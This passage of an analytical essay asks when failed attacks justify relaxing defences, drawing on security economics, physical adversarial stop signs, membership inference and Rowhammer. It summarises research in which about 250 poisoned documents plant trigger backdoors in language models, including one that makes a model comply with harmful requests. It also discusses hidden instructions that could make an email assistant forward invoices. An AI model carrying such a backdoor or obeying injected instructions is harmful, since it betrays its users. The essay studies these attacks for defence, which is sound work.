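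The result is notable because the simple model had no special defence and the attacker had more access than a real intruder would, but elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of it to gradient masking. Their best models use a common component that outputs zero for any negative input, which creates flat stretches like the steps in thermometer encoding. The attack programs may have failed only because they got stuck there, and Athalye and colleagues had urged researchers not to rely on gradient masking. An adaptive attack could test this explanation, but the first paper's argument about access would stand either way.

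### When the attacker has the model

Lack of access to a model can suddenly stop being an obstacle if someone leaks the model or its owner publishes it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case in Gmail. Gmail checks attachments for known malware, then uses a model called Magika to help identify each file's type, and sends the file to a scanner designed for that type. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version, so anyone could compute its gradients.

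The team used those gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change, avoiding any that the file needed to work. Changing 13 bytes caused Magika to misidentify 90% of files across seven common types. With Google's permission, the team then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another account they controlled, and it arrived.

Gradients can therefore be useful against a deployed system. In this case they offered an easier route than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. But the attack required more than fooling Magika. For the Gmail test, the team picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, and they had to remove its file extension, which might stop some recipients from opening it. The attackers were researchers, so the study doesn't show that criminals use gradients.

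The team next tested what would happen if Google removed the access by using a privately retrained copy of Magika in Gmail. An attack developed on one substitute model and limited to changing 10 bytes would succeed 35% of the time, down from 90% with full access. Attackers could regain much of their lost success rate by training more substitute models, so the team added a step that scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it. An attacker with 512 substitute models then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

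Google put this defence into Gmail, although an attacker with full access, or with enough attempts on the real system, could still get past it. Nasr and Carlini, who had broken many defences with adaptive attacks, were on the team. They and their co-authors argue that a practical defence should make attacks hard enough that the model is no longer the weakest part of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend something similar.

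### Deciding what to spend

If realistic obstacles make attacks rare, a company may not need a robust model, one built to withstand adversarial examples. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) offer a simple calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has a lower accuracy of A − z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model misclassifies attacks no more often than other inputs. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. These are equal when z = pA.

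If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, the robust model's accuracy can be only about a thousandth of a percentage point lower than the ordinary model's. These figures leave out the extra computation needed for training, and Raff and colleagues say a robust model can need 100 to 1,000 times as much. They recommend that most companies look first for cheaper protection outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures that reveal tampering with training data.

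The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If each successful attack does ten times as much damage and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using as long as its accuracy is at least about 86%. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan whose proceeds disappear abroad, where the difference could be even greater. The calculation also treats p as fixed. A company that measures p while an obstacle is stopping attackers will underestimate it if someone later finds a way around the obstacle and others copy them.

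An estimate of p is useful only if evidence can lower it as well as raise it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that much security advice rests on claims that evidence can only support. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, since they would have to show that a system without it will never come to harm. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password safe.

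Comparing people who use a safeguard with people who don't may not settle the matter either. If both groups suffer equally, a supporter can say that the safeguard, like a lifeboat, only helps in an emergency, that attackers have found an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the sample. Any of these explanations may be true, but if a supporter can always fall back on one of them, new evidence can lead defenders to add safeguards but never to remove any.

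If a defender answered every failed attack with "a better one may come", the failures would never affect their estimate of the risk, because they could say this after one failure or after a thousand.

Suppose the company with the email assistant lists ten threats but can afford to deal with only three. If it ranks all ten high because a better attack is always possible, the ranking won't help it choose, and it may just protect itself against whatever was last in the news.

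In Herley's example, someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. He also cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most.

Researchers who favour adaptive attacks can accept most of this. Herley himself says that anyone can refute a claim that a defence is sufficient by breaking the defence, which Carlini and his co-authors did repeatedly. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through such counterexamples. Tramèr and colleagues also treated a failed attack as evidence when they accepted that one defence's accuracy was probably close to 37%. Herley's objection applies only to someone who insists that a threat remains serious whatever the test results.

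He proposes stating the conditions under which a claim would be wrong. A company can test the claim "A skilled team with an account and a month to practise could make the assistant forward an invoice" by hiring such a team. It can't test "A sufficiently motivated attacker could do it", because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. If the hired team fails, the company has some reason to worry less about attackers with similar skill, time and access. It has learned much less about an insider, or about what would happen if the supplier published the model.

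## The view that attackers adapt only when it pays

If the hired team succeeds after three weeks, the company knows that someone could make its assistant forward an invoice, but not whether any criminal would spend three weeks on it. Researchers in security economics treat these as separate questions. They argue that most attackers will leave a weakness alone if exploiting it costs more than it brings in.

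In *Security Economics*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalled that people often date the field to a talk he gave. In that talk, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. His first example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks did.

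Incentives affect security testing too. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products, the vendor pays for the evaluation and can choose the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. When a tester chosen that way reports that an attack failed, the result deserves less trust.

### Many victims, many attackers

Anderson wrote mostly about defenders' incentives. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) applied similar reasoning to attackers. They began by asking why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, even though nearly everyone reuses passwords and one survey had found that 20% of users had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password.

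They blame the usual threat model, in which one determined attacker tries everything against one victim, who is only as safe as their weakest point. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that this model can't describe the whole internet. Even with two million criminals, two billion users would outnumber attackers a thousand to one, so very few people can have an attacker of their own.

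Most criminals instead try the same attack on a great many people, without knowing who will fall for it. Florêncio and Herley write the expected profit from attacking N people in roughly this form:

U = (1 − b)(p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first person succumbs and G₁ is what the attacker would gain from them, and so on for the others. C(N) is the cost of reaching all N people, and b is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. The attacker pays to reach everyone but earns only from those who succumb. If enough people are careful, the attack loses money and criminals drop it, so careless users escape too.

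Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program could find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account for every million people tried. If each account holds $100 and 100 criminals use the same trick, they all get into the same accounts and share the money, which leaves each of them $1 per million people. The percentages are only illustrative, and people who post about their dogs may well reveal their usernames too. But even if the true return were a hundred times higher, each criminal would make only $100 for looking up a million people.

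The attacker would do better by picking out vulnerable people in advance, but Herley shows how hard that is. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. On the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it.

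Breaking in doesn't guarantee money either. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive stolen money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley thinks the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, avoids the need for a mule to get money out of a bank, because the victim sends the payment. Herley mentioned it as one other possible strategy, and it has since become a major criminal business.

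An attack may also go unused because criminals have an easier one. Florêncio and Herley describe a technique for using a stolen European chip card without knowing its PIN. They argue that criminals had little reason to use it while European shops still accepted American cards that had no such protection. If so, the absence of attacks is weak evidence of how well the PIN would protect cards once the easier option was gone.

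### A break-even condition

A simplified version of the profit calculation shows when an obstacle should deter a redesign. Suppose an obstacle has stopped an attack, and an attacker would have to spend a fixed amount F to get round it. After that, each target costs c to attack, the attack succeeds on a share s of targets, and each success is worth v after the cost of turning it into cash. With n targets, the attacker spends F + nc and expects to earn nsv. Adapting pays when

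n(sv − c) > F

In an invented example, the redesign costs $50,000, each target costs $1, the attack works on 2% of targets and a success is worth $200. Each target then brings in $4 on average, for a profit of $3, so the attacker needs about 16,700 targets to recover the $50,000. If the redesign cost only $500, about 167 would be enough. Attacking the same product with 1,000 customers would therefore lose money in the first case and make money in the second.

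The other numbers matter as much. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Average profit per target, before the redesign cost | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | About 16,700 |
| Redesign costs $500, perhaps because AI does most of it | $3 | About 167 |
| Success rate falls to 1% | $1 | 50,000 |
| Success rate falls to 0.5% | $0 | No number is enough |
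| Cost per target rises to $5 | −$1 | No number is enough |
| A success is worth $3 million | $59,999 | 1 |

If an obstacle just makes the attack harder to redesign, it protects only a small group of users, because an attacker with enough targets can spread the extra work across them. If it still adds work for each target after the redesign, it can protect any number of people. Herley recommends looking for defences of this kind. One of his examples is address space layout randomisation, which loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker can't simply repeat on every machine what worked on one.

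The email assistant's length limit could fall into either group. If the supplier sets the same limit for every customer, one redesigned message may work on all of them. If each company picks its own limit and handles long messages differently, the attacker may have to start again for each company. Florêncio and Herley conclude that diversity can matter more than strength, so people can get away with bad passwords if those passwords are bad in different ways.

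The last row of the table is the exception, because an attacker who expects to make millions from a single victim doesn't need many victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need a few targets to be worth far more than the rest, and need to be able to identify them. A company known to pay large invoices should therefore rely less on the break-even condition than a small shop using the same assistant.

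A rational attacker will redesign an attack only if doing so would earn more than the best alternative use of the same time and money, not just enough to cover its costs. This may help explain why criminals seldom abandon an exploit that still works.

In practice, though, defenders rarely know these numbers. F would be the easiest for attack researchers to report, since they could record their hours and spending, but hardly any of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed did so. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a redesign would take an afternoon or a year.

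### Waiting to see what attackers do

A defender who can't work out which attacks are profitable could wait to see which ones attackers use. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models when this makes sense. In each round, the defender decides which threats to block. The attacker, who knows the true cost of every attack, uses the cheapest one still open (the weakest link), but only if it is profitable. The defender sees what happened and can block that attack before the next round.

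Fraud on British bank cards followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as they had expected, but criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to cash machines abroad, which lacked the new protection, and to purchases without the card present. Many banks then began issuing devices that check a PIN for online transactions.

Böhme and Moore worked through a case with 25 possible threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. The defender's asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a round, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knew the attack costs exactly would block only the eleven cheapest threats, because the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the defender stands to lose.

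The table compares a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after seeing attacks. Both are unsure of the attack costs. "Return" is the return on security spending.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Choose once: threats blocked | Rounds with an attack | Return | Can react: threats blocked at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
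| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), a defender who can react blocks three fewer threats at the start than one who has only one chance to choose, and suffers attacks more than twice as often. The defender who can react still gets a better return by not paying to stop attacks that never come. With more uncertainty, the defender with only one chance does best by blocking nothing. Böhme and Moore conclude that a security breach may be a side effect of a sensible strategy rather than a sign of incompetence.

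On this reasoning, a failed-attack result can justify leaving a threat until later, even if the defender expects someone to get round the obstacle eventually. But waiting makes sense only if the first loss is bearable. Suppose a defence costs D, an attack that gets through costs L, and the chance of an attack before the defender acts is q. Waiting then costs q(L + D) on average, because a defender who is attacked suffers the loss and then buys the defence anyway. If D is $20,000, q is 10% and L is $25,000, waiting costs $4,500 and is clearly better than buying the defence now. If L is $1 million, waiting costs $102,000 and buying now is better. These figures are also invented, and the calculation is much simpler than Böhme and Moore's model.

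In their example, a successful attack takes half of what the asset earns in a round, so the defender can survive several. The defender also notices each attack and has a fix available before the next one. Payment fraud often meets these conditions, since the missing money shows up on a statement. A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant copy documents to a competitor may not, because the company could go for years without noticing.

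Waiting also looks worse when defences are slow or expensive to set up. Böhme and Moore found that when uncertainty was moderate, large up-front costs made it worth blocking more threats at the start. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends their model to the choice of how much to spend on security during product development.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Some losses can't be undone. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but a hospital can't make published patient records private again. The defender learns which weakness mattered, but can use that knowledge only to protect other people or other data. In such cases, a failed attack justifies relaxing only if it supports a much stronger conclusion, that nobody will find a way round the obstacle while the secret still matters.

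In Böhme and Moore's model, whether a defender should wait depends on how much is at stake, and they say the model includes only the defender's own costs. If a company's customers bear most of the damage, waiting may be rational for the company but bad for everyone else, and Böhme and Moore say that governments may then need to step in. Anderson's cash machines are an example, because the British banks could afford to be careless as long as their customers paid for the fraud.

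### Attackers who don't want money

Anderson himself describes an attacker who doesn't fit the break-even condition. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. Brian's job is to find the software's bugs before Paddy does. Anderson supposes that the software has a million bugs and that each one takes, on average, a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, while Brian gets ten million.

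On those figures, Paddy finds about one bug a year. Brian, with ten thousand times the resources, finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, which would require ten times as much testing.)

Anderson admits that this exaggerates Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to keep up the same pace, and a single fix might remove many bugs. The argument also depends on different testers finding different bugs, more or less at random. If everyone usually finds the same easy ones first, Brian will do much better. But Paddy has one target and doesn't need to make a profit. He is limited by how much his organisation will spend to get the list, and Brian can't look up that amount.

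Attackers without a political cause can be just as indifferent to profit. Herley discusses the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account. Herley replies that they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from what they had. That may be right, but Honan had already lost his data to people who apparently weren't after money.

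The economists mostly answer by limiting their claim. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, fame or curiosity, attackers who know the victim, and skilled groups that pursue one target for a long time. Herley accepts that defending against every attack is appropriate in "high-assurance settings". They argue that ordinary users shouldn't all plan as though they were in Brian's position, because there are too few people like Paddy to attack them all.

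This is a good reply when estimating how much harm a weakness will do across a whole population. It is less useful to an organisation that knows it has enemies, such as a newspaper that has annoyed a government. That organisation can still learn from a failed attack, but it should ask how hard the testers tried, not whether the effort would have been profitable for a thief.

### Attacks packaged for resale

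The break-even condition also assumes that whoever pays for the redesign has to recover the cost by attacking people. A developer could sell the redesigned attack instead. In the earlier example, a developer who spends $50,000 could recover it by selling copies to 100 criminals at $500 each. Each buyer then needs only about 167 targets to break even. The buyers still need about 16,700 targets between them, but no single buyer has to reach them all. The sale also lets 100 people use an attack they couldn't have designed.

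The price may not stay at $500. Anderson notes that the first copy of a program may cost millions while later copies cost almost nothing, and that competition pushes prices down towards the cost of copying. He was describing ordinary software companies, but attack programs are cheap to copy too. If a rival copies the program or someone leaks it, the next attacker's F is close to zero. An obstacle that worked only by making the redesign expensive will then protect hardly anyone.

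Criminals do trade in this way. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian market in attack technology to study what leads criminals to adopt new attacks at scale. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers, and suspects that people who sell such services get much of the money made from cybercrime.

One reply, suggested by Florêncio and Herley's work, is that buyers reduce each other's profits. Suppose three buyers attack the same people, the same 2% fall for all three, and the buyers share the proceeds equally. Each then earns $1.33 per target instead of $4 and, after paying the $1 cost, needs 1,500 targets to recover the $500. With four buyers, nobody makes a profit. This limits how many criminals can profit from the same victims, but it won't help much if the buyers have different lists of targets, or if the first to attack takes everything and the others find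 out only later that they have wasted their money.

Herley adds that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide. It alerts defenders, who can respond, and other criminals, who compete. The early victims are still harmed before defenders respond, so this argument works best for losses that a bank can refund.

He also agrees that everyone has to defend against attacks that spread with little effort. He would neglect attacks that take work on each victim, especially where few victims are profitable and attackers can't tell which ones are. An attack can leave that group without any change to the defender's system if a developer automates the work and sells the tool. A company that has ranked an attack low because it takes an expert a week per victim should check from time to time whether someone is selling a program that does it in a minute.

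## Whether obstacles that stopped one attack stopped the next

Later research on four well-known reports of failed attacks helps show whether an obstacle that stops one attack also stops a redesigned version. The reports concern altered stop signs, poisoned training data, membership inference on language models, and Rowhammer, a way of corrupting computer memory.

### Stop signs seen from a moving car

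Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that altered stop signs posed little danger to self-driving cars, because a car sees each sign from many distances and angles. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then calculated a destruction rate, the share of images that fooled the model on a computer but no longer did after being printed and photographed. For one attack on YOLO, a program that finds objects in pictures, the rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

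Lu and colleagues also fixed altered posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the posters. On one approach it classified a poster as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. They reasoned that a car could ignore a few bad frames by going with the majority.

The experiment had little power to detect whether attacks worked at the longer distance, because YOLO recognised only 28% of the unaltered prints from 1.5 metres. It also used a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed for changes in distance or angle. One result hinted that an attacker could design for distance. A coarser pattern, made to fool a different model, worked better from further away, with its destruction rate falling from 70% to 22%.

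Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an altered sign that worked from most viewpoints. They thought that if no one could, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The reply came five days later, according to the news site Quartz. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) presented a printed picture of a kitten that an image classifier mistook for a computer from a range of distances and angles. Ordinary adversarial images were indeed fragile, and enlarging one by as little as 0.2% could stop it from fooling the classifier. The new picture kept working because its makers had designed it to withstand such changes.

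Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the general method, which they call expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack starts from an image x and looks for an altered image x′ that makes the model as confident as possible in some wrong answer y. In other words, it maximises log P(y | x′) while keeping x′ close to x. But the model in a car never receives x′ itself. It receives t(x′), where t stands for whatever distance, angle, lighting and camera noise apply at that moment. The attacker therefore picks a range T of such changes and maximises an average over all of them:

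E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T

E is the average over T, d measures how different the altered and original objects look, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference. At each step, the program draws a random sample of changes, finds the adjustment to x′ that would help most on average across the sample, and makes it.

Suppose one sticker makes the model 99% confident in the wrong answer from nearby but 1% confident from far away, while another makes it 60% confident from both distances. An ordinary attack designed for the near view would produce the first. Expectation over transformation would produce the second, because its average log probability over the two distances is higher (−0.51, against −2.31 for the first).

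Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images this way and tested each under 1,000 random changes. On average, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a toy turtle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The model called it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and called it a turtle in two. It called a baseball altered to pass for an espresso an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

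An attack designed to withstand a wider range of changes usually requires a more visible alteration, and it isn't guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker planned for. But distance and angle stopped earlier attacks only because those attacks weren't designed to handle them.

Lu and colleagues also objected that the kitten and the turtle had fooled classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a busy scene. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, had put stickers on a real stop sign and fooled a classifier in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car, but they cropped each frame to the sign first. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors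 on that team's photographs and videos. The detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

This obstacle lasted only months. By the end of 2017, three of the four sceptics had made a stop sign that one of these detectors missed, although Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, thought even a person would have had trouble seeing it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their stickers to a later version of YOLO. That detector checks 1,805 boxes in each picture for a sign, so the team designed the stickers to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They also simulated the sign at different sizes and positions. Outdoors, the stickers hid the sign in 63.5% of frames, and a full poster hid it in 72.5%.

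Chen and colleagues used expectation over transformation against Faster R-CNN, the other detector Lu and colleagues had tested. They put an altered sign next to a normal one and drove towards the pair. The detector found the normal sign in every frame. It recognised the altered signs in one of 1,217 frames, over three drives with different designs.

All these teams knew the inner workings of the detector they attacked. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on 15 photographs of one of their three signs, and six recognised it as a stop sign every time. The poster by Eykholt and colleagues did better, but it still fooled a second detector in only 40.2% of outdoor frames.

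### Cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried such attacks on four recent cars from best-selling US brands without knowing how the cars' software worked. They chose three published attacks that had fooled unfamiliar models before, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used them to try to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. They designed the patterns with two different models and tested 30 combinations of attack, design model, sign and car, three times each.

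Only two of the 30 (6.67%) worked. In the original papers, the same three attacks had fooled unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. Both successes hid stop signs from the same car and worked in all three runs.

Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because the 51.6% also came from attacks on models they weren't designed for. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

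An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed during the whole approach, because the car has to detect the sign only once, whereas an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If the approach consists of m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works in each period independently with probability x, then hiding a sign succeeds with probability x^m and making a false one appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

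| Success in each period (x) | Hiding, 2 periods | Hiding, 5 periods | False sign, 2 periods | False sign, 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

When Wang and colleagues re-tested the attack by Eykholt and colleagues with full access to the model, it hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked in every frame from beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have its clearest view of the sign. After accounting for the car's memory of signs it had already detected, they estimated the overall success rate at 6.6%.

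That estimate is rough. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in a little over two seconds, which gives about two periods if it needs a full second to memorise a sign and about 45 if it needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range because they knew only that one second was enough. The periods also probably aren't independent, since a pattern that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. If so, the formula makes hiding look harder than it is.

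Memory also doesn't explain everything that happened on the real cars. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly understand the results. They ran each attack as designed and didn't revise it after it failed, so the 28 failures are much better evidence about these attacks than about what someone could achieve by buying one of the cars and practising on it.

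If the memory explanation is even partly right, attackers should do better by switching goals, and in one study they did. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make patterns that cars recognized as road signs but most people did not. The patterns made two commercial cars display a false speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study of the four cars.

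The 97% measures what appeared on the display, not whether the car braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for their pattern in all ten runs and never for the older patterns they compared it with. But fooling the model doesn't always affect the driving. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) used patterns carried by pedestrians to make a vehicle detect stop signs. In several tests the model often detected a stop sign but the vehicle didn't stop, and the study leaves the reason for future work.

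The change in distance and angle as a car approaches is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss altered signs, although it was the original reason. The better reasons are that a carmaker keeps its model private and that the rest of the car may correct the model's mistakes. Both protect better against attacks that hide a real sign than against attacks that display a false one.

### Poisoned training data

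Federated learning trains a single model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar and colleagues judged that federated learning as companies run it is robust to attacks meant to lower the model's accuracy, because a real attacker would control only a tiny share of the devices.

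Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 phones out of a million, and the server picks 1,000 phones at random for each round of training. On average, one of them will belong to the attacker. If the server also limits the size of the change any phone can send, that phone has about a thousandth of the influence on the round, and the honest phones' changes counteract it.

Large language models seemed to be protected for a similar reason. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need to plant more documents. The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Controlling 0.1% of those tokens would take about 155,000 documents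 of the average length of the study's poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether the percentage mattered. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

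With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. Someone who had tested only 100 might have concluded that models of this size were safe, but an attacker needed at most 150 more documents to succeed.

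In two smaller experiments with different goals, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger made the model comply with them.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the figure of 250. Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless goal, which the team chose partly because they could measure it during training. The largest model was small by the standards of 2026. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. But the volume of clean text gave little protection, although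 it had looked like an obstacle that grew with every new model.

This doesn't overturn the finding on federated learning, because the two attackers have different goals. Someone trying to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the honest data, which counteracts the attack in every round. A rare trigger phrase hardly appears in clean text, so clean text does little to counteract a backdoor, which may be why adding more of it didn't help. The earlier result can still give a company that runs federated learning some reassurance about sabotage of its model's accuracy, but the company would need separate evidence about backdoors.

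### Membership inference on language models

A language model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than other text. The simplest membership inference attacks therefore measure how badly the model predicts a passage (its loss) and classify the passage as training data if the loss is low. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Duan and colleagues, found that such attacks mostly did little better than guessing.

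Duan and colleagues gave two explanations, neither involving a defence. Developers train these models on enormous datasets and show them most passages only about once, so a single passage leaves little trace. New passages also often share many phrases with the training data, which blurs the line between what is in it and what isn't.

Part of the problem, though, was the attacks. A common phrase has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. A stronger attack called LiRA corrects for this by training extra models, known as reference models, some with the passage and some without. It then compares how likely the observed loss is under each condition:

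ratio = P(this loss | trained on the passage) / P(this loss | did not train on it)

In an invented example, the passage has a loss of 2.1 on the target model. Reference models that trained on the passage have an average loss of 2.2, and those that didn't have an average of 2.5. The losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A loss of 2.1 is about 6.5 times as likely if the target trained on the passage as if it didn't. The attacker would have learned much less from the target's loss alone, because 2.1 might be normal for text of that kind.

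Training so many reference models takes a lot of compute, so earlier researchers used either weak attacks on large models or strong attacks on small ones. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a strong attack on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked, so the earlier failures were partly due to weak methods.

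But its success was modest. Hayes and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random passage from the training data as more likely to be in that data than a random passage from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In practical settings, the AUC stayed below 0.7, so even this compute-intensive attack failed to rate the training passage higher in more than 30% of such pairs.

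For most passages, then, the obstacle mostly held. A real attacker would probably do worse than the researchers, who could train reference models on the same kind of data as the target. But a few people may still be at serious risk even when the average risk is low. An attack could identify one unusual medical record with near certainty while doing badly on thousands of ordinary ones, and the AUC would barely change. A hospital should therefore want to know the risk to its most exposed patient as well as the average risk.

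### Rowhammer and the fix for it

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads the same row over and over, it can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip bits in them. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data that their program has no permission to access.

Makers of DDR4, a widely used type of memory, built a protection called Target Row Refresh into their chips. The chip looks for rows that a program reads suspiciously often and restores the charge in the rows next to them before any bits change. The industry promoted this as an effective solution.

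*TRRespass* (2020) describes a program that automatically tried different reading patterns, without information about how each chip's protection worked. Patterns that involved many rows at once changed bits in 13 of 42 memory modules and 5 of 13 phones. The vulnerable modules came from all three major manufacturers, which together had over 95% of the market.

The program found no working pattern for the other 29 modules. A year later, *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) attributed many of these failures to how little the earlier search had revealed about the protection. Its researchers first worked out how the chips chose which rows to restore, then designed patterns based on what they learned. They demonstrated on 45 modules that these patterns caused large numbers of bit changes.

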